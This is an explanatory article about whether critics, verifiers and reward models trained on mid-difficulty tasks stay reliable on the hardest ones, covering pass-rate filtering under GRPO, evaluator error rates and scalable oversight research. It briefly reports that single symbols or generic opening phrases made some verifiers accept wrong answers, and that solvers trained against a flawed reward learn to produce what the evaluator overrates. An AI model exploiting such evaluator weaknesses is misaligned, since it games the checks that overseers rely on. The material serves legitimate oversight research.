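# Whether critics and reward models trained on mid-difficulty tasks stay reliable on the hardest ones

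## Critics, reward models and what makes a task hard

Developers of large language models increasingly use one model to check another's work. They often train the checking model on problems of medium difficulty, because problems that the answering model always or never solves offer no contrast between good and bad attempts to learn from.

Suppose a team builds a checker this way, using competition problems that its answering model gets right about half the time. The checker does well on new problems of the same sort, which the team can confirm because it has the answers. Then the answering model writes a long proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. No one on the team can follow the proof, but the checker judges it correct. All the team's evidence for the checker comes from much easier problems, so how strongly it supports this verdict depends on how a checker's errors change as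 tasks get harder.

### Solvers and evaluators

A *solver* is the model that produces answers, proofs or code; papers also call it a policy or a generator. An *evaluator* is any model that judges a solver's work. Evaluators differ mainly in what they return. A *critic* writes out what is wrong with a piece of work. A *verifier* gives a verdict of correct or incorrect, sometimes after written reasoning. A *reward model* gives a score, which developers use to rank answers or to train a solver. The same language model can do more than one of these jobs, and a verifier's estimated probability of "correct" also works as a score.

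Most reward models learn from human preferences. In the standard method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that people prefer the first response is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training maximises the log probability of the annotators' choices. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another response's score.

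In mathematics and code, reward models can learn from correctness instead of preference. An *outcome reward model* scores a whole solution and learns only from the final result. As Lambert points out, a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning therefore counts as good. A *process reward model* scores each step. Its labels come from human annotators or from what Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, call rollouts, in which a model repeatedly finishes the solution from a given step and the developers count how often the result is correct. All these labels depend on an *answer key*, a trusted source of correct verdicts. It can be a known answer, a test suite, an expert or a formal proof checker (a program that checks proofs written in a formal language), but the team with the new proof has none of these.

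### What evaluators are used for

One use of an evaluator is to choose among a solver's attempts. Later work followed the method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Karl Cobbe and colleagues: the solver wrote 100 solutions to each test problem, a trained verifier ranked them, and the system returned the top one. This method is called *best-of-n*. The usual alternative is majority voting, which needs no evaluator and returns the most common answer. *Weighted voting* combines the two by adding up the evaluator's scores for the attempts that reach each answer.

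Majority voting, best-of-n and weighted voting can each choose a different answer. Suppose a solver makes six attempts at a problem. Three end in 12 and score 0.1 each, two end in 15 and score 0.7 and 0.6, and one ends in 20 and scores 0.95. Majority voting returns 12, the most common answer, and best-of-n returns 20, the answer with the highest single score. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and returns 15, which totals 1.3 against 0.95 for 20 and 0.3 for 12. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), from Qualcomm AI Research, got its best results from weighted voting, which keeps some of the stability of a plain vote. Best-of-n is more vulnerable to a bad evaluator because a single wrong answer with an inflated score can win, and every extra attempt is another chance to produce one.

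The other use is in training, where the evaluator scores the solver's attempts and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the solver to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Mistakes do more harm here than when the evaluator picks one of six answers, because a consistent error in the reward teaches the solver to produce whatever the evaluator overrates, while a wrong pick spoils only one answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of measured verifier errors, cites an experiment in which single symbols or generic opening phrases were enough to win approval. They raised the average rate of false acceptance to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only to 6% for OpenAI's o1.

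### Four meanings of "hard"

Whether an evaluator holds up on "harder" tasks depends on what the word means, and papers use it in at least four ways.

The most familiar kind of difficulty is how hard a task is for people. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, sorts them into five levels. Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard.

Developers training a model usually want to know how often that model solves a particular problem. The *pass rate* is the share of a model's sampled attempts that are correct. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, estimate it from 64 attempts, so a problem with 32 correct attempts has a pass rate of 50%. The pass rate depends on both the model and the problem, so a problem of middling difficulty for one model may be easy for a better one, which solves it nearly every time.

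Zhou and colleagues estimate how hard a problem is for models in general by averaging the pass rates of 15 models. Difficulty for models matches difficulty for humans only loosely. *RIDE* (2025) estimated difficulty from the responses of 35 models using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, and found a rank correlation of 0.34 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). An experiment that trains on problems that a textbook grades as easy has therefore probably included some that are hard for models.

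Tasks also vary in how hard their answers are to check, and this can differ from all of these other kinds of difficulty. Finding the two primes whose product is 10,403 requires a search, but checking that 101 and 103 give that product takes one multiplication. With primes hundreds of digits long, the search becomes enormous, while a computer can still do the multiplication in a moment. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives sudoku as another example of a task that is slow to solve but trivial to check.

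A long proof in ordinary mathematical prose is hard both to write and to check. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for verifiers, three leading models of that year wrote 200 proofs for recent olympiad problems, and human experts marked every step. Although most of the experts had advanced graduate training in mathematics and they had the official solutions, the marking took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per proof. The errors often read smoothly. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators caught this, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B, acting as verifier, marked the step correct.

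Olympiad proofs have a right answer that experts can agree on, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example would be estimating from a body of evidence whether an AI system is safe.

The team with the new proof has conflated two of these meanings of "hard". It chose training problems by pass rate, which measures how hard they are to solve, but it now needs the checker to judge work that is hard to check. Skill at the first may not carry over to the second. The team also cannot measure how far the proof lies outside the training range, because computing a pass rate requires an answer key and the new proof has none.

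### Two ways of being wrong

An evaluator can reject good work or accept bad work, and the two errors need separate measurements. The *acceptance rate for correct work* (the true positive rate) is the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts, and the *detection rate for wrong work* (the true negative rate) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The *Hard2Verify* proofs contain 1,080 correct steps and 780 wrong ones. The counts below are calculated from the rates that the benchmark reports for two OpenAI models. For comparison, they also include a hypothetical evaluator that approves everything.

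| Evaluator | Correct steps accepted (of 1,080) | Wrong steps rejected (of 780) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,019 (94%) | 614 (79%) | 88% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,061 (98%) | 110 (14%) | 63% | 56% |
| Accepts every step | 1,080 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 58% | 50% |

GPT-4.1 accepted 670 of the 780 wrong steps, yet its accuracy was 63%, five points higher than that of an evaluator that accepts every step. If 95% of the steps were right, accepting everything would be 95% accurate. On whole proofs, accepting everything scores 21%, because only 42 of the 200 proofs are correct from beginning to end, and rejecting everything scores 79%. Plain accuracy depends on the mix of right and wrong work as much as on the evaluator. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right work accepted and the share of wrong work rejected, removes that dependence and gives both of these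 useless evaluators 50%.

The same problem affects a more hopeful finding in *Hard2Verify*. When the three solvers judged their own proofs, they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which the paper takes as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But the two shares would be equal for a model that approved all its own steps, so a higher share of correct judgments shows some ability to find errors, though possibly not much.

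*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called *verifier gain*. If you draw answers from a solver, without limit, until the evaluator accepts one, the chance that the accepted answer is right equals the evaluator's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision also falls when correct answers are rare. Verifier gain is this precision minus the solver's own accuracy, so an evaluator that accepts everything has a gain of zero. Across nine benchmarks and 21 post-trained models (models given further training after they have learned to predict text), better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models of the same family. Their gain from checking their own work was no larger than that of weaker solvers.

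Some evaluators lean towards rejection rather than approval. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents, and all 19 leaned this way, accepting between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejecting between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports both tendencies among evaluators of mathematics. One language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A specialised reward model rejected 39.2% of right answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones, which researchers had made by corrupting right answers.

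A panel of evaluators does not necessarily help either. In data analysed in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. The paper also found that both error rates vary with the difficulty of the task, so a figure pooled over easy and hard tasks is misleading. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, using separate rates for each problem cut the error in forecasts of the system's performance from 5.35 points to 2.74. A checker's published error rates therefore describe the mix of tasks on which they were measured, which may include few or none of the hardest tasks.

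### Supervising AI on hard tasks

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably check unaided. The meaning of the term has shifted a little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces it to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which asked how to train a model well with limited human oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues focus on systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills involved. Hiring more supervisors would ease the first problem but do little for the second. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues say supervision can be labels, reward signals or critiques, so critics, verifiers and reward models can all provide it.

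Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, observed in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) that AI progress lets models attempt harder tasks but does not raise the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate. Training on human feedback should begin to fail when models attempt tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike suggested thinking less about agents smarter than their supervisors and more about "trying to supervise agents on hard tasks". Leike said the two framings are in some sense equivalent, but the second is clearer. It is also easier to study, since an experimenter can vary the difficulty of a task today without waiting for a superhuman system.

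In his 2024 talk, Leike framed the problem as making yes-or-no judgements when nobody has the true answer, such as whether an agent's long series of actions harmed anyone. He described two broad approaches, scalable oversight and generalization. Scalable oversight means training AI to help with the judging, because evaluating is usually easier than producing. There are exceptions, since signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's signature. Generalization means supervising the tasks that people can supervise and relying on the model to apply what it learned to the rest. A team that trains a checker on mid-difficulty problems and then uses it on a proof people can't read is relying on both approaches.

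Leike also reported an early test of such a checker from his time at OpenAI. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and recorded the changes, and the team trained a critic to point out flaws. The critic missed markedly fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but those bugs came from the same source as the ones in its training. In a separate test, people had to tell working programs from failing ones without running them. They did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'".

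Leike expected stronger models to give a clearer result. In January 2026, Leike reported in the essay *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic had made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks after working on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the company has labels do not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve.

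## How pass-rate filtering selects mid-difficulty tasks

The team in the opening example trained its checker on problems that its solver gets right about half the time. It chose these problems because of how developers now train both solvers and evaluators. All the recipes described below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. GRPO scores each of a model's attempts at a task relative to its other attempts at the same task, so the model can learn only from tasks on which its attempts have different results.

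### Why a unanimous group carries no signal

In GRPO, a model makes a group of attempts at one task, often 8 or 16. Each attempt earns a reward, in the simplest case 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm computes each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

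Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every attempt's reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from the compute used to generate them. Some recipes add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which still affects training in these cases but doesn't depend on whether the answers were right.

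A model trained with GRPO therefore learns as little from a task that is far too hard as from one that is trivial. This limit comes from the algorithm, since the model could still learn something from a task it never solves if it were shown a correct solution.

If a task has pass rate p, the variance of its reward is p(1−p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. In a group of N independent attempts, the chance that all succeed is p^N and the chance that all fail is (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one success and one failure is 1 − p^N − (1−p)^N.

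| Pass rate | Variance | Chance of a mixed group, N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 0.02 | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four measures of the training signal that all peak at a pass rate of 50%, including the chance that a group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. Perhaps the most intuitive measure is the number of ways to pair a success with a failure. A group of eight rollouts has 16 such pairs if four succeed and 7 if one succeeds.

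Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious argument for mid-difficulty tasks in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They use KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the model with the best version it could become under a drift penalty of strength β. They state that this divergence is at least p(1−p)/(2β²), a lower bound that is again highest when the pass rate p is 50%.

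That inequality does not hold in general. With β = 1 and p = 0.5, the exact expression in the same paper gives a distance of 0.120, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.125. The formula is better read as an approximation for large β. At β = 0.001, which several of the recipes below use, the exact distance is greatest at a pass rate of about 0.1%, so the model may need to change most on tasks it almost never solves. The advantage of mid-difficulty tasks is that a small group of attempts reliably shows how the model should change.

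### The limits in use and what tests of them found

The mildest filter drops groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, then samples more tasks until the training batch is full. This is called dynamic sampling. Stricter filters also drop groups whose pass rates are too high or too low. Bae and colleagues compared different pass-rate limits by training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 16 attempts per problem. Without a filter, the model averaged 26.3% over five mathematics benchmarks. Dropping only the all-pass and all-fail groups gave 27.3%. Keeping pass rates between 20% and 80% gave 29.8%, while 30–70% gave 30.1% and 40–60% gave 29.9%.

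Narrowing the band to 20–80% therefore produced most of the gain. The narrowest band overtook unfiltered training in the fewest updates, but filling each batch took so many extra attempts that training could take longer overall. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a 30–70% band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%.

Filters that cut only the easy end or only the hard end did worse than no filter, with averages between 23.8% and 25.9%. Dropping only the problems that the model solved every time lowered the average by 2.1 points, which is odd because those problems should have contributed almost nothing. This suggests that differences of a point or two in the comparison could be chance. The benchmarks are also small. One more solved problem on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, raises the AIME score by 3.3 points and the five-benchmark average by 0.7.

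Developers also filter open-ended questions, which have no answer key, by pass rate. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter solver on questions whose answers another language model marked against a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. They kept only questions on which the starting model's pass rate was between 20% and 50%. Removing this filter lowered the trained model's score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 76.5 to 69.7. The model had scored 71.0 before this training, so training on unfiltered questions made it slightly worse on those prompts.

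The exact limits mattered less. Zhang and colleagues also tried a harder band (10–30%) and an easier one (40–60%), but they used a different judge for this comparison, so the scores are not comparable with those above. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, the default band scored 71.2, the harder band 69.9 and the easier band 70.3, against 68.6 for the starting model. On a test of legal reasoning, the default band came last of the three, though by less than two points. These results don't show whether harder questions are worse for training, because the harder band contained only 3,500 questions and the default band 8,000. Some experiments on solvers, covered in the next section, favour the hardest problems.

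Zhu and colleagues tried to change the pass rates of tasks the model mostly passed or mostly failed, rather than discard them all. With eight attempts per task, they dropped groups with no successes or no failures and used groups with three to five successes as they were. If one or two attempts succeeded, they replayed the opening of a successful attempt and had the model continue from there, as a head start. If six or seven succeeded, they replayed the opening of a failed attempt, as a handicap. A controller adjusted the length of the replayed part to bring the pass rate close to 50%.

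On real software problems, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched ordinary training's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. A 32-billion-parameter model took 173 hours instead of 268. In a smaller mathematics experiment, training converged in 110 steps with both kinds of replay, 186 with head starts alone and 211 with neither. Much of the gain therefore came from making easy tasks harder, not just from making hard tasks easier. Zhu and colleagues averaged each score over eight evaluations but not over repeated training runs, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. They describe 50% as a target for the reward signal, "not a global curriculum optimum". The method cannot help with a task if all eight attempts fail, because there is no successful attempt to replay.

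Some developers deliberately favour harder problems. For the first stage of reinforcement learning in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), by Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, the developers kept problems with an earlier pass rate of at most 75%, and most were well below that. They also divided by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation when calculating the advantage, which gives rare successes more weight. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is 15, compared with about 3.9 under standard GRPO. A group without any success still contributes nothing.

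### Filters that move with the model

A pass rate depends on the model, so it changes during training. Zhang and colleagues measured it once, on the starting model. Bae and colleagues measured it again at every step, using the same attempts the model was about to learn from. This *online* filter did better than filtering in advance. With a 20–80% band, it averaged 29.8%, compared with 26.3% when problems were selected beforehand using the starting model's pass rates and 28.4% when they were selected using a larger model's.

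An online filter selects harder tasks as the model improves. It may later select a problem that the model now solves one time in ten, and it drops problems that the model has mastered. Bae and colleagues checked this by saving the batches that the filter selected and testing the initial and final models on them. The model in training failed about half its attempts throughout, but both fixed models failed more often on the later batches than on the earlier ones, so the selected problems had become harder.

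When a program generates the tasks, developers can adjust the difficulty directly. Washbourne and colleagues trained on 400 kinds of automatically generated puzzles and started each kind at the difficulty where the model succeeded about half the time. They made a puzzle harder when more than 70% of the attempts in a group succeeded and easier when none did.

These methods bring the training tasks closer in difficulty to the hardest ones, but a gap remains. A 20–80% filter always excludes tasks the current model solves less than 20% of the time. It also needs a way to grade the attempts. If there is no answer key, another model can grade them, as in *QUBRIC*, but the pass rate is then only as reliable as that model's grades. For the team with the unproved theorem, the training tasks would still have been easier than the new proof, even with a moving filter.

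One good reason to leave out tasks with a pass rate of zero is that many of them are broken. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a weak and a strong model 16 times on each problem in a large collection. They dropped problems that the strong model never solved, reasoning that these were often ambiguous, mislabelled or unsuitable for training. They also dropped problems on which the weak model beat the strong one. They found that these usually had a wrong answer in the key, which they suspect the weak model had memorised.

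Zhang and colleagues describe a task that was impossible without being hard. They asked a language model to narrow a vague question about safe testosterone levels, and it produced one about the exact limit in a particular medical guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six criteria on the resulting checklist, so the question would have looked very difficult to anyone who saw only its pass rate. When the rewriting started from points that a good answer should contain, the result was a scenario about an athlete's blood test, and 10 of the 13 criteria separated better responses from worse ones.

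Filtering that improves a model's performance on one kind of task can worsen it on another. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on their harder, filtered mathematics problems instead of the unfiltered set, its AIME score rose by 5.9 points, but its score on a set of simple programming tasks fell by 9.2.

### Filtering problems and filtering judging tasks

All the filters so far select problems for a solver. An evaluator's training task pairs a problem with one or more pieces of work to judge, and developers can filter it by either of two pass rates.

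One measure of difficulty is the solver's pass rate on the problem, which the team in the example used. Problems that the solver gets right half the time are useful because they supply equal numbers of right and wrong answers. But the pass rate is a poor measure of how hard any particular answer is to judge. One wrong answer may contain an arithmetic slip that any evaluator would notice, while another wrong answer to the same problem may give a plausible argument that misses a case.

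The other pass rate is the evaluator's own, the share of its judgements on one item that are right. GRPO depends on this rate when the evaluator is the model being trained. If an evaluator judges the same proof eight times and is wrong every time, all eight judgements get the same reward and the evaluator learns nothing from its mistake. This can happen however hard the solver found the underlying problem.

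Published methods for training judges and critics share no common rule for filtering tasks by difficulty. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained CTRL, a critic for programs. They cut 26,443 programming problems to 18,820 by removing malformed problems, duplicates and overlaps with their tests, but set no limits on difficulty. They relied on GRPO itself to screen out problems that were too easy or too hard, and presented this as a benefit because it concentrates training on problems where the quality of a critique matters.

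In CTRL, the critic writes eight critiques of a program, and the solver revises the program after each one. A critique's reward depends on whether the revised program passes its tests, not on a verdict, so a lucky guess that the original program is wrong gets little reward by itself. But this makes the critic's pass rate depend on the solver's skill. Even a perfect diagnosis of a very hard program gets no reward if the solver cannot act on it, so the hardest problems can drop out of the critic's training even when its critiques are correct.

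CTRL's critiques nevertheless brought larger relative gains on harder competition problems. That is encouraging, but the gains start from low success rates and measure whether repaired programs work, so they don't show how often the critic's verdicts were right.

The DeepSeek-GRM recipe, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), explicitly filters out easy items but not hard ones. The model writes a critique and scores each response from 1 to 10. It earns a reward of 1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 if not. Before reinforcement learning, the developers removed items that a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, judged correctly three times out of three, and kept those it got wrong.

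In an earlier stage of fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues found that models rarely judged some items correctly within a few attempts. For these items, they put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and trained on the resulting critiques. This let them use hard items that GRPO would have wasted. However, a model given the verdict may not search for the flaw, and Liu and colleagues observed that hinted critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

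In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reasons in writing before choosing the better of two responses. They describe cleaning the training data but no pass-rate filter. They discarded about 30% of one dataset because a formatting marker appeared in every rejected response and in none of the accepted ones, so a model could have learned to pick the winner from the marker alone. During reinforcement learning, the model judged each pair seven times, with a reward of 1 or −1.

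Before that, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write examples of good judging. About a quarter of the examples reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat tasks. The developers kept those items by giving OpenAI's o3 the correct verdict and the faulty reasoning and having it write a corrected version. Hard items therefore stayed in the training data here too, as examples to imitate. In the reinforcement learning stage, an item on which all seven judgements agreed would still have contributed nothing.

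### What a filter can do to a critic's blind spots

As a hypothetical calculation, suppose developers applied a standard 20–80% filter to a critic's own pass rate. The critic gives eight independent yes-or-no verdicts on each item, and the filter keeps items with two to six correct verdicts.

The first item is a proof so far beyond the critic's ability that the critic can only guess. Its verdicts are right half the time, and the filter has about a 93% chance of keeping the item for the training set. The second item is a proof with a subtle flaw that the critic catches in 2% of its attempts. The filter has about a 1% chance of keeping this item.

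Lucky guesses distort pass rates much less for solvers than for critics and reward models. A solver that finds the correct four-digit answer in half its attempts is not guessing, so a 50% pass rate shows that the task is within its reach. But a model that gives yes-or-no verdicts or chooses between two responses would be right half the time by guessing at random. Pass-rate filtering favors tasks with pass rates near 50% because they are expected to produce the most learning, so it can select tasks on which a critic or reward model is only guessing.

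Items on which the critic is guessing may still be useful for training. If the verdicts that match the answer key come from slightly better reasoning, training can reinforce that reasoning, but if they match only by luck, the updates are noise. The pass rate alone cannot distinguish these cases. It also cannot show whether an item the critic nearly always gets wrong exposes a real blind spot or has a mistake in its answer key, and the two call for opposite treatment.

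Larger groups help if the developers also relax the filter's limits and drop only unanimous groups. If the limits stay fixed, larger groups make the filter exclude the subtle flaw more reliably, because they measure the pass rate more accurately.

| Item | 20–80% filter, 8 verdicts | 20–80% filter, 64 verdicts | Only unanimous groups dropped, 8 verdicts | Only unanimous groups dropped, 64 verdicts |
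|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic guesses (right 50% of the time) | 93% kept | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Subtle flaw (caught 2% of the time) | 1% | under 0.1% | 15% | 73% |
| Same flaw, caught 10% of the time | 19% | 1% | 57% | 99.9% |

With 64 verdicts and the looser rule, the critic would learn something from the subtle flaw on about three passes out of four, but this would take eight times the compute. A filter that removes only easy items, like the one for DeepSeek-GRM, would almost always keep the item. The critic still might not learn from it, because DeepSeek-GRM's training used groups of four, and at a 2% catch rate only about 8% of such groups would contain a correct verdict.

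Graded scores can also provide a training signal when all of a critic's verdicts are wrong. Suppose the critic gives the flawed proof probabilities of being correct of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95. All three verdicts are wrong, but if the reward rises as the probability falls, the third attempt earns the most. Bae and colleagues extend their analysis to graded rewards and again tie the signal to the variance, which is not zero in this example. The risk is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it turns tiny differences in score into advantages of ordinary size. This is useful if the critic scored 0.95 instead of 0.97 because it weakly detected the flawed step. If the difference is random, the critic trains on noise as strongly as it would on a real difference. DeepSeek-GRM gives graded scores, but its reward depends only on whether the best response came first, so most of this information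 goes unused.

Finally, developers can filter again as training goes on. If the critic does not get better at catching the subtle flaw, ten rounds of the 20–80% filter with eight verdicts have only about a 10% chance of admitting the item at least once. If practice on more obvious errors raises its catch rate to 10%, each round has a 19% chance of admitting the item, and at a catch rate of 30% the chance is 74%. Refiltering can therefore admit items with flaws the critic used to miss, but only after learning from easier errors has begun to raise its catch rate on them. Developers who do not want to depend on that have to add the difficult items some other way, for example by retraining a verifier on harder proofs.

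## Models trained to answer at one difficulty and tested at another

Pass-rate filtering leaves the hardest tasks out of training, so a model's performance on them depends on how well it generalizes from mid-difficulty tasks. Much of the research on this question tests models that solve tasks rather than models that evaluate solutions, and its results look contradictory. In one well-known paper, training on easy questions prepared models for hard questions nearly as well as training on hard ones did. In a later one, the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew, and training sometimes made performance worse.

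### The 2024 case for easy training data

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked whether developers need hard training questions, which are expensive to label and which even experts often get wrong. The experiments used four public sets of questions. ARC contains school science questions, mostly from grades 3 to 8, and a subset of MMLU covers science, mathematics and computing at high-school and college level. StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K has school maths word problems.

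Hase and colleagues sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty. Six concern difficulty for people: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh is the probability that four smaller language models assigned to the right answer.

Their main model was Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023. They supervised it in three ways: by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, by training a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, and by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. The last two methods used 160 examples. They then tested the model on hard questions only and calculated the *supervision gap recovered*:

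(accuracy after easy training − accuracy with no training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy with no training)

Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training, 60% after training on hard questions, and 58% after training on easy ones. Training on easy questions then recovers 80% of the gap, because it gains 8 of the 10 percentage points gained by training on hard ones.

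With examples in the prompt, the six main comparisons gave estimates between 72% and 100%, but some are much less certain than others. The estimate was 96% ± 10 points for ARC questions sorted by grade and 72% ± 93 points for StrategyQA. The StrategyQA range is wide enough that easy examples could have been worse than none or better than hard ones. The measure divides by the benefit of hard training, so it becomes unstable when that benefit is small. If hard training had improved the score by only two points in the example above, a one-point error in the easy-trained score would change the result by 50 percentage points.

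The recovered share of the performance gap fell as the difficulty gap widened. On college questions, Llama-2-70b recovered 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues warned that performance may begin to decline once the difficulty gap is large enough. In a more upbeat summary for the Allen Institute for AI, *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, Hase (2024) described college-level scores after third-grade training as "almost as good" as those after college-level training. That description fits the results for Mixtral, another model in the paper, better than those for Llama.

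Hase and colleagues concluded that the easy examples drew out knowledge the model already had, however hard the test question was, since ten school questions cannot teach a model college chemistry. To check that the examples did more than show the answer format, they also tried trivially simple questions in the same format, and the results differed from those with real examples.

Hase and colleagues inferred that "the scalable oversight problem may be easier than previously thought". Training on easy questions can even work better when the labels on hard ones are less reliable. In one test with deliberately corrupted labels, training on easy questions with 10% of labels wrong beat training on hard questions with 20% wrong. But the paper acknowledges that every test question had a reliable answer, so the results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably answer,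 such as unsolved scientific problems. The team with the unproved theorem faces such a question. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during their original training.

### Ten levels of difficulty

In November 2025, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenged this picture with a finer scale of difficulty that ignored human opinion. Like *RIDE*, they used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers were language models. If model j has ability θⱼ and question i has difficulty βᵢ, the probability of a right answer is

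1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

This has the same form as the formula for reward models, with ability and difficulty replacing the two scores. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When every model answers every question, this version of the theory ranks questions in the same order as the share of models that get them right, so the result is close to an average pass rate over a very large number of models.

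Kordi and colleagues took models' answers from a public leaderboard, which had between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each dataset. The six datasets were ARC, GSM8K, the hardest level of MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries). They divided each dataset by difficulty into ten equal bins, from bin 0 (the easiest) to bin 9 (the hardest). Each bin held about 76 questions in MuSR and about 1,200 in MMLU-Pro.

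They then fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. They scored each model by how much its accuracy changed from before this training.

Models generally improved most on bins next to the one they had trained on, and the benefit shrank with distance. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bin 0 did well on the neighbouring easy bins but deteriorated quickly from bin 5 upwards. Across the datasets, as the gap widened in either direction, accuracy eventually dropped below that of the untrained model. On BIG-Bench Hard, for example, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions. Training on ARC changed almost nothing in any bin, while on GSM8K the Qwen models' gains carried over to other bins moderately well and the Llama models' gains hardly at all.

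As in *RIDE*, difficulty for models correlated poorly with difficulty for people. The strongest rank correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. In MATH, the correlation with reasoning steps was −0.08. The hardest bin included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, which both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm done by dams was in the easiest bin.

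### Why the two papers disagree

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated generalization partly because it used only two or three levels of difficulty. A coarse split can hide a decline because "easy" and "hard" tasks may be close in difficulty. In ARC, for instance, Hase and colleagues counted grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard. Their results with third-grade and eighth-grade examples fit the later finding that benefits shrink as the difficulty gap grows. But training still clearly helped across their widest gap, from third grade to college, so finer bins don't explain why training would do harm.

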